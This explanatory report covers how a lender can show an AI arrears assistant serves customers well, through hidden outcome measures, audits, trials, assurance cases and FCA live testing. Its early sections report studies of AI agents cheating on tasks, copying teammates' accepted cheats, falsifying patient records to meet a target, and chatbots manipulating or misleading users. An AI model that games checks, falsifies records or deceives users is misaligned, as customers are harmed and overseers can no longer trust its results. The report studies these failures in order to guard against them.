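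Telling a model not to cheat helps, but not reliably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest warning cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form. A lender that tells its AI assistant "do not pressure customers" would have to measure whether the instruction worked.

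Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In a test where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with no submissions to copy, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

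These agents were trying to pass automated checks, not serving customers, so the percentages don't apply to a lender. But suppose each copy of the arrears assistant can read notes on how other copies closed similar cases. One copy records that customers agree sooner if it doesn't ask about their hours, and others follow its example. If a reviewer marks that note as wrong but leaves it in the shared record, Vaid's results suggest that some copies would still follow it. The lender should delete the note, then check the copies that had already read it.

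### Keeping an outcome measure out of the objective

The lender could tune the assistant on early signs, such as whether customers are up to date after two months, and use the six-month outcome only to judge the result. Neither the assistant nor the software that adjusts it would have any information about that outcome, so neither could learn to raise the number without helping the customer.

Some evidence suggests that this works. The study of the hospitals' four-hour target used deaths as a separate measure of this kind. At OpenAI, the expert testers' impressions were not part of the training, and they were the only check that picked up a problem. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on such evidence even when its live trials look good.

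But a separate measure helps only if it covers the right harm. Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots for flattery and toxic language, which were not part of the objective, and neither test detected the chatbot that targeted 2% of users. Adding general safety examples to the training improved the scores on these tests, because the examples were similar to the tests, but the therapy chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour.

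A hidden measure also loses value once managers use it to choose between models. Suppose the lender's hidden measure is the share of customers with no default on their credit file after six months. It doesn't identify people who kept up their payments by borrowing from family. Each quarter, engineers who can't see the measure build ten variants of the assistant, and managers launch the one that scores best on it. Assume the variants' true benefits and the measure's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the benefits and 0.75 points for the errors.

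The winning variant will raise the measure by about 1.9 points on average, of which 1.2 are real and 0.7 are error. Each quarter's variants start from the previous winner, so the errors accumulate. After two years, the measure will have risen by about 15 points but the true rate of good outcomes by only about 10. The managers optimised the hidden measure by choosing the winners, even though no one trained the assistant on it. Testing on new customers each quarter wouldn't remove a lasting error like this one.

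The problem gets worse as real improvements become harder to find. If the standard deviation of the variants' true benefits later falls to 0.25 points and the errors stay as large, only a tenth of each further measured gain will be real.

The lender could slow the build-up of error by using the hidden measure only to block bad launches. If managers rejected the worst tenth of variants and chose among the rest on other grounds, the error would grow about an eighth as fast. The real gain from using the measure would also fall to about an eighth, so the lender has to decide whether it needs the measure more for choosing variants or for checking outcomes. It could also keep a second measure that it never uses to make choices, such as a yearly survey of customers' total debts. If the first measure kept rising and the second did not, the lender would know that the first had stopped working.

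### Paired measures and fixed definitions

Another safeguard is to pair two measures so that gaming one makes the other worse. The lender might pair the containment rate with the share of all customers who have paid, agreed a plan or reached a debt adviser by day 14. If 5,000 customers who would have got help from staff give up instead, containment rises from 85% to 90% and this share falls by five percentage points. Repeat contact works less well as the second measure. It rises when the assistant closes chats too early, but not when customers give up, because they count as contained and don't come back.

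Even a well-chosen pair of measures may not be enough. At Wells Fargo, employees used simulated funding to meet targets for both the number and the quality of new accounts.

If the lender trains the assistant on both measures at once, their relative weight also matters. Suppose a flattering answer gains two points for approval and loses one for quality. If quality has a weight of 80% and approval 20%, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, flattery raises it by 0.2. OpenAI explains its April update in a similar way, as it believes that new signals weakened the main one. A firm that adds a measure to an AI system's objective should therefore test the whole combination again, even if each part worked well alone.

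Fixing definitions before launch, as the lender does for its cohorts and the researchers did in the credit card trial, stops managers from changing them to suit the results. But it doesn't stop anyone from meeting a definition in name only, as the hospitals did when they relabelled trolleys as beds.

The records a definition is applied to also need protection. In the medical trial task, the agent had permission to edit patients' files and met the target by changing their data, without changing the definition of an eligible patient. The arrears assistant should be able to read a customer's recorded income and propose a correction, but a separate system should store the original and the history of changes. Otherwise the assistant could make a plan look affordable by raising the income figure, and every later check would use the false figure.

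Li and colleagues did not test whether removing that permission reduces violations overall, and none of these experiments compared paired measures with single ones. The case for both safeguards rests on reasoning and on examples of people gaming measures, so the lender should test them in its own trials before relying on them.

### Human audits and late outcomes

In a random audit, people read conversations that neither the assistant nor its managers chose. If the assistant treats 2% of customers badly, a random sample of 300 conversations will almost certainly include some of the bad ones. But reviewers may not recognise them. If they spot only a quarter of the bad conversations, there is a 22% chance that they will find none. It makes sense to sample extra conversations with customers the assistant might single out, such as people who have mentioned an illness or a bereavement.

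Audits have exposed false figures before, as with the hospital waiting lists. Li and colleagues provide some evidence that AI could help with audits. In a separate review, the models rated 83% of their own rule-breaking runs unethical. However, falsified records are fairly easy to recognise, and the same model might approve a polite conversation that leads to a bad plan.

The threat of an audit may also discourage people from cheating, but it doesn't deter an AI system in that way. An audit changes the system's behaviour only if the lender acts on the findings, and the effect depends on how it acts. Williams and colleagues used an AI filter to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking test the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to recognise. A lender that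 feeds all its audit findings back into training may likewise teach the assistant to avoid only the faults that reviewers notice. The lender should keep some audits out of training and use them to decide whether the assistant is fit to stay in service.

The last safeguard is to check the customer's outcome after someone has earned a reward for the early result. Suppose the lender pays its supplier £10 for each repayment plan. A careful version of the assistant would agree 60,000 plans and customers would keep 48,000 of them, while a pushier version would agree 70,000 and customers would keep 42,000.

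| How the lender pays the £10 | Careful version earns | Pushy version earns |
|---|---|---|
| All when the customer agrees | £600,000 | £700,000 |
| £4 when she agrees, £6 if she keeps the plan for six months | £528,000 | £532,000 |
| £3 when she agrees, £7 if she keeps the plan for six months | £516,000 | £504,000 |

Even if the lender holds back more than half of the money, the supplier would still earn slightly more from the pushy version. The supplier earns more from the careful version only if the lender holds back more than £6.25. The lender also has to check what customers gave up to keep their plans, or the supplier could earn the second payment from customers who used their rent money to keep them.

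The credit card trial showed that late checks can find things that early ones miss. This supports measuring late, but it doesn't show that delaying payment makes suppliers or managers behave better. The AI experiments don't show this either. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether training over more steps made the chatbots more or less manipulative. Their simulated users also existed only during the conversation, so the experiments couldn't measure whether a plan failed afterwards.

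## Combining the evidence into a case a regulator can test

The lender now has dashboards, cohort results, complaints, case reviews, a trial and audits, and some of them will conflict. If it sends everything to the FCA, a supervisor will have to guess what each item is meant to prove. The lender should first write down its claims, then match each one to evidence that can support it.

### Six claims, in order

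| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The lender counted the right customers | Cohorts fixed in advance and checked against the loan ledger, with a range for missing results | Figures for people who replied or stayed |
| Their results were good by a stated standard | Six-month outcomes compared with a threshold the lender has justified in writing | Containment, reply times, satisfaction |
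| The assistant did not make results worse than the alternative | A randomised trial or holdout group, or else a comparison with similar customers | Before-and-after figures, simulated customers |
| This holds for groups at risk | Cohorts by type of need, paired tests, and case reviews where numbers are small | The overall average, or "no significant difference" in a small group |
| It still holds after changes | Results by version, a continuing holdout group, repeated pre-launch tests | A trial of an earlier version |
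| Nobody gamed the measures, and no software did | Random audits, and an outcome measure that the lender never uses to tune or choose versions | Several measures that all improve when a customer gives up |

The order matters because later claims rely on earlier ones. If the lender left out the 20,000 customers who never replied, its rate of good outcomes is wrong, and so is any comparison that uses it. Gaming could undermine any of the other claims, so the lender has to check for it in every measure it relies on. Complaints are not in the table because they can refute a claim but do little to support one.

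An assistant that raises the rate of good outcomes from 60% to 65% has helped customers, but it still falls short if a prudent lender would have reached 74%. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) shows that firms are unsure which comparison counts. Respondents asked whether an AI model is ready when it performs as well as a person or must be significantly better, and whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed. The lender needs to compare its assistant with both its staff and its threshold. An accuracy figure can't replace either comparison, because it doesn't show what happened to customers who got a wrong answer.

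If a supervisor is 90% sure of each of six claims, and the doubts are independent, she can be only 53% sure that all six are true (0.9⁶ = 0.53). The lender should therefore usually direct any further spending to the weakest claim. If she is 95% sure of five claims and 60% sure of the sixth, she can be 46% sure of all six. Raising the weak claim to 90% brings that to 70%, while raising the other five to 99% brings it only to 57%.

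### How an assurance case works

An assurance case is a structured written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, where they are usually called safety cases. A good one has four parts, and the lender might fill them in like this:

- **Claim:** version 3 of the assistant does not lower the rate of good outcomes by more than two percentage points compared with staff.
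- **Evidence:** the six-month results of a randomised trial.
- **Argument:** a random draw decided who got which service, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the service.
- **Known doubts:** the assistant may have freed staff to give the comparison group better help than usual, and the supplier may have changed the model since.

Without the argument, a supervisor has only documents. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises firms to prepare a "supervisory evidence pack" that includes an inventory of AI systems, committee minutes, risk assessments, model tests and records of corrections. A supervisor may well ask for all of these, but the lender could supply them all without reporting any customer's outcome.

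The known doubts are the easiest part of a case to neglect. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards open. To counter this habit, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* asks authors to search for "defeaters", reasons the claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one.

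Researchers have adapted the method for AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways to argue that an advanced AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, outside controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to assist serious cyberattacks. *Ethical assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2022) extends assurance cases from safety to goals such as fairness, which is closer to what the Duty requires.

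An argument from inability could be useful to the lender. If a separate program blocks any plan that takes more than 80% of a customer's recorded spare income, the assistant can't agree to such a plan, whatever the supplier does to the model. But the argument depends on the accuracy of the record. The shop worker's £150 plan took 75% of the spare income on her form, so the program would have allowed it.

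Most experience with assurance cases comes from engineering, and even there the effect of writing the case is hard to separate from that of careful design. A lender can also write a persuasive case for a bad assistant. The format's main advantage is that a supervisor can see where to look for the mistake.

### A case for the arrears assistant

Suppose the lender has added the question about working hours to both services. It then randomly assigns 16,200 customers to version 3 of the assistant or to staff, and follows all of them for six months.

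| | Assistant | Staff | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome, all customers | 6,075 of 8,100 (75%) | 5,913 of 8,100 (73%) | +2 points (+0.6 to +3.4) |
| Good outcome, seriously ill customers | 243 of 405 (60%) | 255 of 405 (63%) | −3 points (−10 to +4) |
| Came back about the same problem | 1,863 (23%) | 1,458 (18%) | +5 points (+3.8 to +6.2) |
| Complaints recorded | 16 | 32 | Half as many |

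There were 16 fewer complaints, but 405 more customers had to come back, which seems contradictory. Perhaps people ask the assistant follow-up questions that they wouldn't have bothered to phone about. Or perhaps its first answers don't help, and some returning customers are complaining in messages that the software files as queries.

The lender can find out by having staff read the chats of 300 of the 1,863 customers who returned. Suppose they find an unrecorded complaint in six customers' chats. Scaling up to all 1,863 gives about 37 more complaints, or 53 in total, although with so few cases the total could be between about 30 and 96. The lender can't claim that the assistant reduced complaints until it has checked the staff's records in the same way.

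The result for good outcomes still holds despite the rise in repeat contact, because repeat contact is a proxy and the lender has measured the outcome itself. But having to ask twice is a burden for someone worried about money, and the lender should find out why it happens.

The result for seriously ill customers is inconclusive. About 5,000 of them miss a payment each year, so the assistant could be denying a good outcome to 500 of them or providing one to 200 more. The gain for customers overall isn't enough, because the Duty requires the lender to look for groups that fare worse.

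The lender could honestly tell the FCA:

> Of all customers assigned to version 3, 75% had a good outcome after six months. This is above our threshold of 74% and two percentage points better than our staff achieved. We do not yet know whether version 3 serves seriously ill customers as well as our staff do. We do not claim that it reduces complaints.

The lender should next read the files of the 162 seriously ill customers in the assistant's group who didn't have a good outcome. If many of them gave up at the same step, it can fix that step without waiting for more data. If it finds no clear cause, it can launch the assistant for other customers, keep 5% of them as a holdout group, and continue to assign seriously ill customers at random. After a year, each group would have about 2,500 seriously ill customers, and the range would narrow to about 2.7 points either way. The trial's stopping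 rules and safeguards should still apply.

Two other claims are still unproven. The trial covered only version 3, so the lender has to repeat its pre-launch tests when the supplier changes the model and then watch the holdout comparison. It should also check credit files after a year, in case customers kept up their plans by borrowing elsewhere.

### AI Live Testing

Some firms are already gathering evidence through AI Live Testing, part of the FCA's AI Lab. It is open to firms that have a mature prototype and plan to launch it soon. They test it in real conditions with support from the FCA and Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI. In *AI Live Testing*, Towers (2026) lists the three phases as discovery, framework validation, and testing of the AI system, which includes a shared evaluation. A firm therefore seems to settle how to judge the system before testing it.

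Towers, who runs the FCA's data science unit, distinguishes the AI system from the model inside it. The system also includes the setting and its risks, governance, the role of people, evaluation methods, and the controls on inputs and outputs. The whole system is the right thing to test, because a test of the model alone would have missed the shop worker's problem, which came from a form that asked for her last payslip.

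The first group, which joined in October 2025, consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. According to the FCA, their projects included AI for debt resolution, which is similar to the arrears assistant, and AI for financial advice, complaints handling, and helping customers with spending and saving decisions.

Eight firms began testing in April 2026: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and, for a second time, Scottish Widows. The FCA (2026) says they are working on support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, payments made by AI agents, and checks on money laundering and customer identity. Testing will finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

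Respondents to the FCA's proposal hoped that live testing would replace static documents with observations of how AI behaves under stress. Some suggested that consistently good outcomes might be enough assurance even if nobody could explain the AI's internal workings step by step. But 52 of the 67 respondents were not regulated firms, and they included consultancies and AI specialists that may sell assurance services.

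The evaluation will probably contain more about how the systems behaved than about how customers fared. Testing runs from April to December, so only customers who first encounter a system by the end of June will reach a six-month check before it ends. The participating firms are also volunteers with unusual access to the regulator, so their results may be better than other firms would achieve. Even so, it would help firms considerably to see one worked example comparing a system with the old service, along with the FCA's view of the comparison's weaknesses.

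### Do firms know what will satisfy the FCA?

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee accused the financial regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm". According to The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*, the committee also complained that firms had "little practical clarity as to how existing rules apply". It wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on the consumer protection rules and on the assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI could cause harm.

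Many firms and lawyers share at least the complaint about clarity. The law firm Burges Salmon told the committee that the regulatory environment might limit "braver adoption". In the LawFuel article, Latham & Watkins write that firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to make AI-specific rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new uses. A few respondents to the live testing proposal blamed senior managers' duty to take "reasonable steps". Managers who don't know what that means for AI may fear personal consequences and hold back. One firm said people expected AI to be nearly perfect even when it already did better than a human could.

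This hesitation can hurt customers too. If the arrears assistant is two points better than staff, 2,000 people miss out on a good outcome for every year of delay.

The FCA replied in April. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quotes it as saying it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because of the speed of change. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had already said that the technology changes "every three to six months", as BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) reports. A rule that took a year to make would then be two to four changes behind. Colorado's experience supports the FCA's position, since its regulator still had no testing rule for insurers five years after the law passed. Firms would also treat a fixed numerical test as a target.

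The FCA rejects the charge of inaction. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) lists the work the FCA cited, including a 2024 explanation of how its rules apply to AI and a "Supercharged Sandbox" where firms can experiment with realistic data and computing power. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach to AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England also disputed the "wait and see" label.

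The FCA's argument is convincing against detailed rules about technology, but the committee had asked how the existing rules apply. It accepted that prescriptive regulation is difficult when technology moves fast. An answer to its question need not go out of date quickly, since a lender will have to count the customers who never reply whichever model it uses. The FCA could publish a few complete evidence cases that it found adequate, including the doubts that remained, without telling anyone how to build an assistant.

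The October 2026 paper on good and poor practice was a step in this direction, but the industry is divided on what it wants. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the trade body's members would like non-binding examples, while others want clarification only where there is evidence of a problem. The second group has reason to be wary, since Ropes & Gray expect examples of good practice to shape supervisors' questions, and a cautious firm may therefore treat a non-binding example as a rule.

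### The case for process evidence

A firm that knows which outcomes to measure still has to wait for them. Suppose the lender's supplier releases a new model every three months. A customer who starts with version 1 in January reaches her six-month check in July, when version 3 is being introduced. The outcome data will always be about an assistant that the lender no longer uses. Rathi's point about the speed of change is therefore an argument not only against fixed rules but also against relying on outcomes alone.

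Outcome data is also too noisy to reveal rare but serious harm. Suppose 50 customers a year tell the assistant they are thinking of suicide, and it replies with a payment reminder. They are 0.05% of customers in arrears, while chance alone typically moves the monthly rate of good outcomes by up to a percentage point. The lender therefore has to test before launch that the assistant passes such messages to a trained person at once, and then check the logs every day. For harms like this, the case should rely mostly on evidence about the process.

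The PFS, a professional body for financial advisers, argues that good governance and processes can address the risks of AI without AI-specific rules. But good processes can still fail customers, as the shop worker's five completed steps did. Respondents to the live testing proposal warned that a model can behave very differently in use than it did in validation.

The lender can give a process check more weight once it has tested the check against past outcomes, as it does with its early proxies. Suppose that, in past cohorts, customers kept to their plans for six months in 80% of cases where the plan was based on current income, but in only 45% of cases where it was based on old payslips. The lender can then count each day how many new plans use current income, and treat a fall as an early sign of harm.

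Past enforcement suggests that the FCA takes process failures seriously in their own right. In 2020 it fined Lloyds Bank and two companies in the same group £64 million, partly because staff had not consistently gathered enough information to assess what mortgage customers in arrears could afford. In 2024 it fined HSBC £6.3 million for failing to consider customers' circumstances properly when they missed payments. The Lloyds group also paid about £300 million in redress, and HSBC paid about £185 million. These cases concerned human staff and conduct before the Duty, so they don't show what the FCA would accept as proof from a firm that uses AI. But they should concern a lender whose assistant never asks about a change in income.

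It is uncertain how readily the FCA would act over AI. BCLP reports Rathi's assurance that the FCA would intervene only in "egregious failures that are not dealt with", but the lawyers quoted by Law360 expect a crackdown. Rathi's remark gives firms a reason to find and correct their own mistakes, but it is not a legal defence. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA plans to use AI to analyse firms' activities and intervene more quickly, so it may also notice problems sooner.

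### What a small firm can reasonably do

Much of the cost of evidence is the same whatever the size of the firm. If a trial, audits and a written case cost £200,000 a year, the lender pays £2 for each of its 100,000 customers in arrears. A lender with 2,000 such customers would pay £100 each. It would also learn less, because a trial with 1,000 people in each group can reliably detect only differences of at least five to six points. Respondents to the FCA complained of the cost of validating every model, and HSF Kramer highlight a warning in the Mills Review that the fixed costs of AI may systematically favour large incumbents.

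The small lender's customers are entitled to the same standard of outcomes, so it has to support the same six claims, but with evidence that takes less work to gather. Checking that it has counted all 2,000 people is easy. If 600 of them don't have a good outcome, one person who reads 20 files a day can review every case in six weeks. The larger lender has 30,000 such files, which is too many to read in full.

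The comparison with staff is the hardest part, and the supplier may be the best source of evidence for it. If 50 small lenders rent the same assistant, together they have 100,000 customers in arrears, enough for a good trial. Each lender would then need to check that its own customers and settings are similar to those in the trial. The supplier has an interest in a favourable result, though, and respondents to the FCA said some suppliers are unable or unwilling to disclose known biases and margins of error. A small lender should therefore put access to the trial data in the contract. If the supplier refuses, the lender can still use the assistant to draft messages and leave the repayment plans to its staff.
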